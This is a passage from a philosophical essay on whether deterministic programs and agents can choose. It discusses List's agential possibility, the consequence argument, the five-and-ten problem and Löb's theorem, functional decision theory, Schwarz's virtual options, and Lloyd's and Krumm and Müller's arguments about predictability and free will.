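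A system with four detailed states, or micro-states, is enough to show how this works. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4. The system is deterministic, and its only possible histories are

1 → 3

2 → 4

Now suppose that states 1 and 2 look the same in the coarser description, which calls both of them "considering A and B". State 3 is "plays A" and state 4 is "plays B". In the coarser description, the histories become

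considering A and B → plays A

considering A and B → plays B

The histories start in the same coarse state and then diverge, so the coarse description branches although the detailed one doesn't. List defines a system as deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some moment agree forever. The detailed histories meet this condition because they never agree at all. The coarse ones don't meet it, because they agree at the first moment and differ at the second. Not every grouping of states produces branching. If the coarse description also merged states 3 and 4, there would be only one coarse history.

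List defines an action as agentially possible at a given time if the agent performs it in some coarse history that matches the actual one up to then. In state 1, the system can physically play only A, but both A and B are agentially possible. He can therefore reject the second premise of the argument. Determinism implies that only one future is physically possible. To conclude that the agent has only one possible action, we need what he calls the linking assumption, that this is true whenever only one future is physically possible. The four states are a counterexample to that assumption if agential possibility is the right sense of "possible for the agent".

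The obvious objection is that this branching only reflects what the description leaves out. The system is in state 1 or state 2, and anyone who knew which could predict what it will do. McCarthy gives a similar example, in which three observers try to predict a chess program's move. Superhuman Martians can calculate the move by following the electronics. Someone less powerful can run the same program on another computer. An ordinary chess player may be able to rule out the disastrous moves but not predict which of two others the program will make. McCarthy calls the chess player's model a nondeterministic approximation, and nobody would conclude from it that the program really had two possible moves.

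List answers that a coarse state doesn't depend on what a particular observer knows. A gas still has a temperature after we learn the position of every molecule in it. In the same way, he thinks, learning someone's exact brain state doesn't change what she believes or which actions are open to her. For List, the relevant level of description is the one our best theory of agency uses. The objector can accept that beliefs and temperatures are real and still ask why a possibility that exists only at the level of agency should count as a real alternative for the agent.

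List's rule also gives our game program fewer alternatives than one might expect. If the coarse description includes the board position, the scoring formula and the rule that the program plays the highest-scoring move, these fix A and nothing branches. There is a branch only if the description leaves one of them out, as "considering A and B" does. A similar problem would arise for people if psychology found laws that fixed each action from beliefs and desires. List accepts that new science could force us to give up his view, though he thinks it would then also threaten our practice of explaining people by what they believe and intend. He denies chess computers free will on other grounds, because he thinks we can explain them equally well without treating them as agents.

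### The past and the laws

The objection that all these alternatives are merely hypothetical has a more rigorous form, the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen has defended in several versions. *Dennett and Taylor’s Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* (Gustafsson, 2020) gives a basic version. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither the past nor the laws are up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either.

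Let P₀ be a complete description of the universe at some time before there were people, L the laws of nature, and P the statement that our program plays A. Gustafsson's stricter version, with the program in place of a person, goes like this:

1. Determinism implies that P₀ and L together entail P. So if P were false, P₀ or L would be false.
2. Suppose the program could do something such that, if it did it, P would be false.
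3. Then it could do something such that, if it did it, P₀ or L would be false.
4. Nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, P₀ might be false.
5. So the program could do something such that, if it did it, L would be false.
6. But nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, L would be false. The supposition in step 2 is therefore wrong.

Taylor and Dennett attack a version that relies on a different rule, under which anyone who has the power to cause one thing also has the power to cause whatever it entails. They say that an action causes something only if, at least in nearby worlds, it wouldn't have happened without that action. On that account, the rule fails. Suppose that a lamp will fall only if Betty pushes it. She has the power to make it fall, and its falling entails that something moves. But other things would be moving whether or not she pushed the lamp, so she doesn't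 have the power to cause it to be the case that something moves.

Gustafsson replies that the argument doesn't need this rule. It is enough that Betty can do something, namely push the lamp, such that something would move if she did it. This ascribes no further power to her. Steps 3 and 5 rely only on rules of this weaker kind, so Taylor and Dennett's objection doesn't apply to them. *How to Make Beta Better* similarly argues that van Inwagen's newer version is logically valid, although his original wasn't. If so, a compatibilist who wants to keep alternative possibilities has to reject a premise.

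A compatibilist could reject step 4, the fixity of the past, or step 6, the fixity of the laws. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports that many philosophers are unwilling to reject either. Rejecting one seems more acceptable if we notice that the same problem arises for things that aren't agents. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws also entail where a thrown stone lands. If it had landed an inch further left, the past or the laws would have been different. We can say this without thinking that the stone had any power over them. A compatibilist can likewise say that if the program had played B, something earlier would have been different, but playing B would not have caused that difference.

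Gustafsson anticipates this, and his premises don't rest on the absurdity of changing the past. He says that when we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we try to keep the remote past as it was, so it seems that the past would have been the same. For the laws, he appeals to the view that they are in some sense necessary, or that it is implausible that anyone controls them. The compatibilist has to answer that, in a deterministic world, we can't keep every detail of the remote past fixed unless we let the laws vary.

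The consequence argument also shows what each sense of "could" changes for the program to play B. Cutting a wire doesn't change the past but suspends a rule, because the signal on the wire no longer follows from the state of the automaton that sends it. In a real computer, an engineer could do this without breaking any law of nature by attaching a battery to the wire, but then the engineer would have made the move. A different chooser in the same situation has a different makeup and therefore, if the laws are the same, a different history. Taylor and Dennett openly allow small differences in the past.

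List's alternatives share the agent's past at the level of beliefs and goals, but not at the physical level. In the four-state example, the alternative to 1 → 3 is 2 → 4, which starts in a different micro-state. This holds generally, because by his definition of determinism two different physical histories can't agree up to any moment. The history in which the agent does otherwise must therefore differ from the actual one in microscopic detail, however far back we go. List can reply that when we ask what someone could have done, we hold fixed her circumstances and state of mind, not the positions of particles. His opponents think his own assumptions count against him. *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter, 2019) offers a probabilistic model meant to show that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level too.

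The four states show why that conclusion is appealing. If states 1 and 2 are equally likely, the probability that the system plays A is one half, given only that it is considering A and B. Given that it is in state 1, the probability is 1. The system is always in one state or the other, so the probability of one half always leaves out some of the facts. List would say that it doesn't have to include them, because an explanation in terms of agency doesn't use them.

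Yudkowsky's reading needs no change to the past or the laws, because it concerns what the program does while it searches. For the same reason, it doesn't satisfy an incompatibilist, who requires that the program could have played B with exactly the same past, code and scores. Yudkowsky agrees that no deterministic program could do this, but he denies that choosing requires it. It is hard to say what the program lacks. If it scored A at 7 and B at 3 and could still sometimes play B, it would sometimes play a move it had just rated as worse.

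## An agent that reasons about its own decision

The searching program predicts its opponent's moves but never tries to predict its own. Suppose an engineer gives it a copy of its own code so that it can predict its next move in the same way. It might then discover, before comparing A with B, that it is going to play A. Some philosophers think an agent in this position has nothing left to decide.

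### Betting on your own order

These philosophers were writing about people. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Amanda Askell, 2019) describes the central question as whether a person can treat an action as a live option while assigning a probability to taking it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought not. Spohn expected almost everyone to find it absurd that a person should have probabilities for what he controls and "can actualize as he pleases". Alan Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and replies that he does not find the idea absurd.

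Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that someone who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. He also defends the stronger claim that she shouldn't assign any probability to taking a particular option, not even 50%.

Levi supports the strong claim with an argument about bets. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 dollars if she orders red. She controls the order, so she can buy the bet, order the wine she wanted anyway and collect the money. She gains if the bet costs less than 10 dollars and breaks even at 10. If the highest price she would pay measures how strongly she believes she will order red, she is certain of it. By the weak claim, white is then no longer one of her options, and the rule "take the best option" has nothing to rule out. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice is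 empty if its rules never rule anything out, so he gives up the probabilities that agents would assign to their own choices.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to this argument because what the diner would pay for the bet combined with ordering red doesn't show what she would pay for the bet alone. Levi replied that she could consider the bet alone only if she didn't control the order, and then she wouldn't be deliberating. That may be right, but it suggests that bets are a poor way to measure beliefs about things the bettor controls, not that she has no such beliefs. Levi allows that she could have them without contradicting herself, but he thinks they would be useless to her in deciding.

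Hájek points out that a diner who is still deciding can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. He also shows that Levi's ban would extend beyond the agent's own choice. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Under the ban, he can't assign a probability to her worrying until he decides. If he has a twin who faces the same decision and will choose as he does, he can't assign a probability to the twin's choice either.

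In her reply to Hájek, Vavova instead describes the thesis as the claim that it isn't rational to take predictions about your own choice into account when you make it. Hájek's petrol example doesn't count against this version. The diner can be almost certain that she won't drink the petrol, as long as she refuses because of what it would do to her and not because she predicted she would. A program that reasons about its own code can fail to separate its prediction of a choice from its reasons for making it.

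### Five dollars or ten

A program must take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note, and it keeps what it takes. It knows its own code and the rules. The 10 is obviously the better choice, but researchers in agent foundations found a natural way of writing the program that makes it take the 5. They call this the five-and-ten problem.

Let A be the amount the program takes and U the amount it ends up with. By the rules, U = 5 if A = 5, and U = 10 if A = 10. The program works as follows:

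1. Search for a long but limited time for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y".
2. If the search finds one in which x is greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

The trouble comes from the program's logic, in which "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the program doesn't take 10, the statement "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is any other statement that begins "if A = 10".

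Let S be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Suppose S has a proof short enough for the program to find. The program then takes 5 at step 2. This makes S true, because the rules guarantee the first half and the second half is true whenever A is not 10. So if S has such a proof, S is true. The program has access to its own code, so its proof system can prove this too.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that a proof system that can handle basic arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S" only if it also proves S. This is surprising because "if S is provable, then S" seems harmless, since we would expect anything with a proof to be true.

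The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose L is provable. Then the system proves "if L is provable, then S". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Together, these give a proof of S, and we are assuming that if S is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, then S. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, S follows.

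Similar theorems cover searches of limited length, so with enough time our program finds a proof of S and takes the 5 dollars. It makes no logical mistake, and everything it proves is true. It rejects the 10 dollars because of S, which is true only because the program rejects the 10 dollars. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor describes how an agent's certainty about its own action can be self-fulfilling in this way, and calls the misleading statements "spurious counterfactuals".

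### Doing what you have proved you won't do

One repair adds a step at the beginning. If the program finds a proof that it won't take a certain amount, it immediately takes that amount. Researchers call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

Suppose again that S has a short proof. Taking 10 would give U = 10 by the rules but U = 0 by S. U can't be both, so a few more lines prove that the program doesn't take 10. If the new step searches far enough to find this longer proof, the program takes 10, and S is false. A proof of S would no longer make S true, so we can't apply Löb's theorem. If the proof system proves only truths, the program finds no proof that it won't take 5 or that it won't take 10. It also finds no statement in which x is greater than y, and it takes 10 at the last step.

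The program never has to carry out its threat. Anyone who trusts the proof system can use the argument above to show that the program will take 10, but the program can't find a proof of this during its search. The rule therefore stops the program from ruling out an option before it chooses, which is something like what Levi's weak claim requires.

The repair has a problem case called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses only because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It then has no ordinary reason to cross, so it would cross only because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. "Crossing leads to an explosion" is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it, so the agent doesn't cross, even though it could have done so safely. In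 the comments on her post, Taylor agrees that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that use the chicken rule.

Greedy John doesn't have this difficulty because McCarthy's term Result(a, s) takes an action as input, so the result of taking 10 is 10 whatever John does. If we wrote our program the same way, it would take the 10. This approach becomes harder to apply when something else in the world runs the same code as the agent.

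### One function in two rooms

Suppose an engineer puts two copies of one program in separate rooms and gives them identical information. Each copy can keep 1 dollar for itself or send 3 dollars to the other. A copy cares only about its own payment, which is

| | The other copy sends | The other copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| This copy sends | 3 | 0 |
| This copy keeps | 4 | 1 |

If a copy treats the other's action as fixed, it always earns a dollar more by keeping. Both copies reason this way, so both keep and each gets 1 dollar.

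In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a different way of reasoning, called functional decision theory. They treat the decision as the output of a mathematical function, f, that takes the agent's situation and returns an action. Both rooms contain a machine that computes f, so the agent asks which output of f would be best. Both copies do whatever f returns, and each gets 3 dollars if they send and 1 dollar if they keep, so f returns "send".

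Neither copy signals to the other or causes it to act. Their actions match because they run the same computation, just as two pocket calculators given the same sum show the same answer. According to functional decision theory, an agent should take such connections into account when it decides.

The engineer could also replace the second copy with a lookup table of the program's answers. The table would contain "send" because f returns "send", so the program would have the same reason to take it into account, even though the table doesn't compare options. Functional decision theory shows how one decision can take effect in several places without requiring a chooser in each.

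The theory has a serious gap. In this situation f returns "send", and that is a mathematical fact, like 7 + 5 = 12. To evaluate keeping, the agent has to suppose that f returns "keep", which is like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition implies that each copy gets 1 dollar and also that each gets a million.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to change the output of f in its model of the world and leave everything unrelated to f unchanged. But they have no general account of what is related to f, and they acknowledge that this is an open problem. For example, it is unclear whether the agent should also suppose a different output for a program that computes f by another method, or for one that agrees with f in 99 situations out of 100.

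### The robot that read its own code

Taylor doubts that anyone will solve this problem. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, and then turns left although it felt able to turn right. Later, the robot runs the code on the same observations and gets "left". It would still like to believe that it could have turned right. This seems to require a possible world in which the same code returns "right", but no such world is possible, because the code's output for those observations is fixed. We can reason about a contradictory world only until we reach the contradiction, so Taylor looks for approaches that don't need such a world.

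In what she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had turned right. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows from each action. Once it knows, the other action is no longer possible from its point of view. A drawback is that which actions count as possible depends on who is considering them. An observer who has already run the code can't consider the alternatives that the robot considered, and so has trouble judging whether the robot decided well. An agent that reasons this way can also run into spurious counterfactuals.

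Taylor preferred another proposal, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a function that gives an action for everything the agent might observe. The same code can't produce two policies, so if the robot had turned right after reading its code, it would have had different code and would have read that instead. The robot can therefore consider turning right without imagining a contradictory world, but it has to imagine a different past in which, for example, its programmers wrote something else.

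A commenter objected that this past might be very different. Suppose the robot has often faced the same two paths, and left has always paid 10. To consider going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps such robots mostly exist in worlds where going right pays 100. The robot would then go right, even though right pays only 5 in its own world.

Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger, because it requires imagining that code which reliably maximises reward goes right when left is obviously better. She may be correct, but the commenter's worry remains. The robot needs to know what reward it would get here by going right, and it learns little about that by considering what sort of world would have produced a robot that goes right.

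### Eating a berry

So far we have described the agent's options as "take 10" or "turn right". In *Objects of Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) argues that acts like these can't be quite what an agent chooses between.

In one of his examples, you find a bush and wonder whether to eat a berry. It is a blueberry, but you think it might be a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose you put the chance of poison at 10%, and give a value of 1 to eating a blueberry, −50 to eating a tutsan berry and 0 to eating nothing. The expected value of eating a berry from the bush is

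0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1

so you shouldn't eat it. But if we call the option "eat a blueberry", the chance of poison given that you take the option is zero, and its expected value is 1. The description is true of what you would do. It is still the wrong one to use, because it includes something you don't know.

Schwarz considers a stricter rule, under which something is an option only if you can become certain of it just by deciding on it. Suppose you know that one of two berries is a blueberry, but not which one. You can be certain that eating the blueberry is in your power, yet deciding to eat it won't make you certain that you are eating it. The rule therefore correctly excludes "eat the blueberry" as an option.

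It also excludes nearly everything else. Even "eat a berry from the bush" fails, because your arm might have stopped working. We could change this to "decide to eat a berry", but Schwarz doesn't see why you must be absolutely certain of what you have decided. Such descriptions also don't distinguish enough options. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an expert marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the rifle, and in effect chooses between thousands of positions of his joints. The marksman has no description for most of them, and "decide to shoot at the target" fits them all.

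Jeffrey's own solution was to treat an option as a gamble. A robot on a smooth floor doesn't have the option of moving left, but it might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If it learns the floor is slippery, the probabilities might change to 0.5 and 0.5. Schwarz thinks this is nearly right but doesn't explain how the robot works out which gambles are available.

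Schwarz proposes giving the robot a separate internal label for each command it can send to its motors. The robot chooses between these labels, which he calls "virtual" options. A label doesn't describe a movement, an intention or an electrical signal, and it has no logical connection to anything else the robot believes. The robot has to learn what tends to happen when it picks each one.

Suppose that moving left is worth 10 to the robot and staying put is worth nothing. Label X leads to moving left with probability 0.8, so it is worth 8. Label Y starts a slower but reliable manoeuvre worth 6. The robot picks X. When the robot learns that the floor is slippery, X drops to 5, so it picks Y. The robot still has the same options, but its beliefs about them have changed. The marksman can also have thousands of labels without thousands of descriptions.

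Schwarz thinks we should understand all rational decision-making this way, although he admits that human control of movement is more complicated. His proposal doesn't cover every case. If a demon watches your brain and will strike you down as soon as you are about to decide to turn left, you have a label for turning left but can't pick it. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

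### Almost correct

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz uses the same kind of robot to explain why choices seem to come from outside nature. He begins with a man called Jack, who can go to town by bus for £2 or by chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it, because hiring it wouldn't make him rich. When we evaluate an option, we consider what it would lead to and ignore what would have led to it, as though the choice had no cause.

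This is a problem if choices do have causes. Schwarz imagines a woman called Jocasta who believes that the world obeys certain deterministic laws. When someone asks her whether it does, she says yes, because she wants to tell the truth. But if she had said no and the past had been the same, the laws would not have held, so "no" would have been true. If we instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary, the same problem arises when someone asks her about a past event that would have been different. To get the obvious verdict that she was right to say yes, we have to keep both the laws and the past fixed while changing her answer, which is impossible if the laws are deterministic.

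Schwarz concludes that we ordinarily think of agents as having a power to "will" things. In this picture, nothing in nature causes acts of will, they aren't random, and the agent always knows which ones are available. He says the picture looks crazy but is almost correct.

To explain how it could be both, he describes a robot called J. If J issues the command X₂, its processor sends a current down a red wire, which usually raises its left arm. J has learned this by trial and error, and it knows that a wall may get in the way. But J's database contains nothing about what would cause it to issue X₂. Schwarz argues that this is good design, because a robot that connected its commands with earlier events might pick one merely because it preferred the past that went with it, like Jack hiring the limousine in order to be rich. Doubting whether its commands are available would be equally pointless,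 because J wouldn't be deciding anything if it were switched off.

From J's point of view, its commands are always available and have effects but no causes. In reality, J's goals and information cause a signal in a wire. Schwarz calls the acts of will "fictions" and suspects that the only correct alternative is to describe agents as physical systems, which would be far too complicated to use. J's case explains how we could come to think of our choices as uncaused even if they aren't. It doesn't prove that we are built like J, and Schwarz only suspects that we roughly are.

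J's design would also help with the five-and-ten problem. Separate labels wouldn't be enough, because a robot that had proved it would take 5 might still conclude that its command for taking 10 would fail. J would avoid this by ignoring anything it knew about its own next action and evaluating the command only by what usually follows from it. The drawback is that J would keep its dollar in the two-room game, because the other copy's action is not an effect of J's command.

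### When the machine says that it is free

Schwarz thinks the picture fits J's point of view but is false of J. Blum and Blum, by contrast, think their Conscious Turing Machine can rightly claim free will while it consciously evaluates its options, even though it is deterministic and operates in a deterministic world. They argue that it has limited computing power and must finish the evaluation to find out which option it will pick.

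Not knowing the result can't be the whole explanation, because a program calculating the millionth digit of pi doesn't have the digit until it finishes, yet it doesn't choose the digit. The machine's result, by contrast, depends on how it values its options. If it had valued them differently, the same process would have led it to pick another one, whereas no preference built into the pi program would change the digit.

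Blum and Blum may not really disagree with Schwarz, because they are discussing different beliefs. The machine would be right, in Blum and Blum's sense, to believe that it has several options and hasn't yet settled on one, but wrong to believe that nothing has already fixed which one it will choose.

Taylor has also developed an account of free choice that starts from the agent's point of view, whereas McCarthy and Drescher start with a machine and ask what it has to do to count as choosing. Taylor's agent observes, calculates and acts, and Taylor defines causes by what such an agent could test. For example, an agent could refute the claim "if someone strikes this match, it will light" by striking the match and seeing it fail to light.

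She then considers the claim "I will do whatever this function returns". If the agent can compute the function in time, it can do something else, so the claim can't be a law for that agent. But the agent could refute the claim "I am running on this computer" only by acting differently from the computer at some moment. If it simulates the computer step by step to predict that moment's action, the moment will have passed before it finishes. The agent can therefore believe that it is running on a deterministic computer and still treat its next action as open.

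The account shows that the two beliefs can coexist, but a determinist can accept all of it, because she claims only that something fixes the agent's action, not that the agent can calculate it in advance. Taylor would reply that the determinist is describing the world from no agent's point of view, and that a claim about the world gets its meaning from what some agent could observe or do. Someone who already thinks agents are just physical systems has little reason to accept this reply, because Taylor assumes from the start that agents can act in more than one way.

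### Options, or a model of options

A critic could accept everything in this section and still say that these agents only model themselves as having options. A model can be useful without being true, as when an engineer leaves air resistance out of a calculation. Similarly, a robot that needs to treat several actions as open in order to compare them may still have only one open to it.

But there are facts about a robot's options as well as about its model of them, so we can check the model against the robot. Suppose J has a ninth command, X₉, whose wire the factory forgot to connect. J may treat X₉ as a way of raising its right arm, but it would be mistaken. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz counts a decision as available if some change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and says that an agent can do something, in the sense that matters for decision theory, if an available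 decision would bring it about. With suitable goals, J would issue X₂ and its left arm would go up, but no change in its goals or beliefs would raise its right arm by way of X₉.

The critic can answer that these are facts about what J would do if its goals or beliefs were different, and that with its actual goals and beliefs it will issue only one command. This returns us to the dispute over what "could" means, which a robot's knowledge of its own code doesn't settle.

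Under Schwarz's test, an agent can have options without a model of itself. The searching program has no representation of itself, but it would play B if its scoring formula favoured B. If we count that formula as its goals, it can play either move. The table program has no goals or beliefs to vary, so it has no options under this test, even if its programmer lists the legal moves beside every entry.

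## Whether a genuine choice must be unpredictable

Some people think that a machine makes a choice if nobody can know what it will do without running it. The idea draws on a common worry that a perfect predictor would take away our freedom. If it would, perhaps a machine that no predictor can predict has some freedom. *The Free Will Function* (Hossenfelder, 2012) reports a survey at a 2011 conference on the foundations of physics, in which 17 of 40 respondents thought that a perfect predictor of their choices was possible, and 18 of 38 said that such a predictor would undermine human free will.

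### A program that does the opposite

Suppose an engineer changes our board-game program so that it receives a prediction of its move before it plays. If the prediction is A, the program plays B, and if the prediction is B, it plays A, so every prediction it receives is wrong.

The program is still easy to predict. An engineer who sees someone type "A" knows that the program will play B. She can write that prediction down and keep it hidden from the program, but she can't give the program a correct prediction. The same would be true of a lamp wired to turn off when someone predicts "on".

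A stronger version of the argument works even if the program is given no information. Let P be a predictor that reads the code of any program and always outputs A or B. We write a program D that contains a copy of P. D runs P on D's own code (there are standard methods for giving a program access to its code) and then makes the opposite move, so P is wrong about D. We can do this for any such predictor, so none of them is right about every program.

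It doesn't follow that some program defeats every predictor. Another predictor, Q, could predict D correctly by running it, waiting for the copy of P inside it to finish, and reporting the move that D then makes. Q is still wrong about a different program that contains a copy of Q.

P could avoid its mistake only by sometimes failing to output a prediction. If P ran D to predict its move, D would run P, which would run D, and so on forever, and neither would produce a move.

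### What Lloyd proved

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies arguments of this kind to decisions in general. He considers "deciders", which take a question and either answer yes or no or never answer. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate whatever process a decider uses, so he intends his results to apply to a dog deciding whether to fight or flee as well as to a computer program.

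His first result adapts Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever finish. No program can predict, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach a decision and what that decision will be.

Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit of T steps, and counts silence as a no. A computer can now predict every decision by running the decider for T steps. But Lloyd shows that no general method can always do it within the limit. Suppose we number the deciders and the questions, and the first few answers are these:

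| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | no |

We define a new set of answers by reversing the diagonal. Decider 1 answers yes to question 1, so the new answer to question 1 is no. The new answers to questions 2 and 3 are no and yes. This set differs from each decider's answers on at least one question. If the full table includes every decider that works within the time limit, none of them gives all the new answers.

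Suppose a general method could predict any decider within the limit. We could then produce the new answers by running that method and reversing its result, and the reversal takes hardly any extra time. This procedure would itself be a decider in the table, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than T. The computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that a number of steps roughly proportional to T² is enough.

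Lloyd's proof shows that a method that has to work for all deciders will be too slow for some of them. It does not establish his further claim that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computing as we do to make them. A particular decider may be very easy to predict. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, describe a machine that computes an enormous prime number, discards it, and stops without printing anything. The calculation could take a very long time, but anyone who has understood the code knows immediately that there will be no output.

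Lloyd gives an example from his own life. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

### One program at a time

Even if no method predicts every program, we may still be able to predict a particular one. A problem is undecidable if no single method solves all of its infinitely many cases, but any one case may still be easy. For our game program in a given position, one of two very short programs, "print A" and "print B", gives the right prediction. We may not know which, but no theorem about undecidability prevents us from finding out. The lookup-table program is even easier to predict, because we can look up its move.

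One argument for "computational free will" starts from the fact that no algorithm can determine what an arbitrary decision algorithm will do on an arbitrary input, and concludes that decision algorithms can really choose any of their options. This doesn't follow, because the premise only rules out a single method that works in every case, while the conclusion requires each algorithm to be unpredictable by itself.

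A defender can fall back on the simpler claim that nobody can know the output of a function without computing it. This is true of every program, but only because any reliable way of getting the output counts as computing the function. Suppose a program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. Someone who multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result also gets 5,050, and has computed the same function without doing the program's additions.

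The simpler claim also implies that a light switch has free will, since we can predict what the switch will do only by working out what it does. A defender could accept this and add that an immaterial soul would be no freer than the switch, because nobody could know its choices in advance either. But people who believe in such a soul usually think that nothing fixes its choices in advance, not merely that nobody can know them. This difference remains if prediction is possible but extremely slow, because a choice that takes a long time to work out is still determined (*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, 2026).

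### Four questions for a machine

Lloyd mostly uses his theorems to explain why deciders feel free. His "Turing test" consists of four questions that a system asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

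A system that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is a decider, but it has only two internal states and can't model itself. A phone's operating system comes much closer. It decides which apps run and how much memory they get, and it has to take its own needs into account. Lloyd thinks programmers could enable it to answer questions about its decisions, and that it would have to say it doesn't know them until it has run its algorithms.

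Lloyd admits that the test is easy to cheat, because anyone can build a device that always answers "yes, yes, yes, no". He replies that the test is for the system's own benefit, so a system that cheats fools only itself. This is reasonable for a test of what a system believes about itself, but it means that passing gives an outsider no evidence that the system chooses.

Lloyd also says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. That is too strong unless the fourth question is about all of one's decisions. Most people know quite well whether they will go to work tomorrow, and his theorems rule out only a decider that can always predict its own decisions.

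### A second cook in the safe

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller try to argue from the difficulty of prediction to something closer to actual freedom. They start with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. We can predict a planet's orbit without following each of the planet's molecules, but we can find out what some processes do only by simulating them in nearly full detail. Wolfram suspected that this explains why human will appears free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free.

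Krumm and Müller agree that a lack of shortcuts isn't enough, and use the example of John, a cook in a deterministic world, to illustrate what they think is missing. One night, a machine scans John and his flat in perfect detail, and a computer locked in a safe begins to simulate them. In the morning, John remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. When someone opens the safe, the computer's simulation shows him making the same omelette.

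Krumm and Müller argue that what should matter is how the computer got the answer, not whether it finished before or after breakfast. If it could have done so without anything that corresponds to the memory of his wife, John has reason to worry that the memory wasn't needed. But perhaps every successful prediction has to include a counterpart of that memory. If so, and if we identify John with the pattern of his thoughts rather than with a particular brain, he is the source of the decision both in the kitchen and in the safe. They call this property computational sourcehood.

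A universal computer can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of that machine. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for a large class of machines, any universal computer doing this will, for most inputs, pass through exact copies of the machine's successive states. The standard universal computers in textbooks work like this, but Krumm and Müller haven't proved that all universal computers must. Much of their paper is about how hard it is even to state the conjecture properly.

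The main difficulty is saying what counts as a copy. The computer in the safe won't store John's state in the same form as his brain does, so we need a rule for reading it out. If the rule must take the computer's state unchanged, hardly anything contains a copy of anything else. If we allow any computable rule, a clock that only counts its own ticks will "simulate" John. The rule can take the number on the clock, say 500, run John's program for 500 steps, and report the result, so the rule does all the computing. Allowing only fast rules doesn't prevent this.

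The earlier version of Krumm and Müller's paper, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), describes the opposite problem. A universal computer could simulate John step by step while encrypting all the working memory it isn't currently using. Its memory would contain all of John's states, but no simple rule could extract them. Krumm and Müller conclude that the rule should preserve structure, so that two similar states of John correspond to two similar states of the computer. They don't yet have a definition that meets all their requirements.

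Even with a good definition, sourcehood would be awkward to apply to our game programs. The lookup table predicts every move of the searching program without searching. The conjecture avoids this problem by considering machines with infinitely many possible inputs, most of which no finite table could cover, but our game has finitely many positions. By the standard applied to John, the searching program isn't the source of its moves in this game, unless we count the run that filled in the table. The conjecture is also meant to cover many computations that nobody would call choices, such as weather simulations. So sourcehood might be necessary for choice, but it can't be sufficient.

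### Unpredictable even in principle

Sabine Hossenfelder, also a physicist, requires a stronger kind of unpredictability for free will. She first requires that nobody except the agent could predict its action, even in principle. She thinks this isn't sufficient, since we might be unable to predict an action only because we can't get the information. She therefore also requires that the action not follow from all the information available at any earlier time. She rules out random actions too, because the agent wouldn't be in charge of them.

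Hossenfelder constructs a mathematical example that meets these requirements, although they seem to rule out every possibility. Her agent always has ten options, numbered 0 to 9, and chooses by reading the digits of some number backwards from a starting point. If the number were pi and the starting point were the eighth decimal place (3.14159265), the agent would choose 5, 6, 2, then 9. In her example, observers don't know the number, and the starting point is so far along that the agent won't reach the decimal point for a very long time. She calls the rule that gives the digits a "free will function". It determines every choice, so nothing is random, but she argues that nobody could work out the next choice from a record of past ones.

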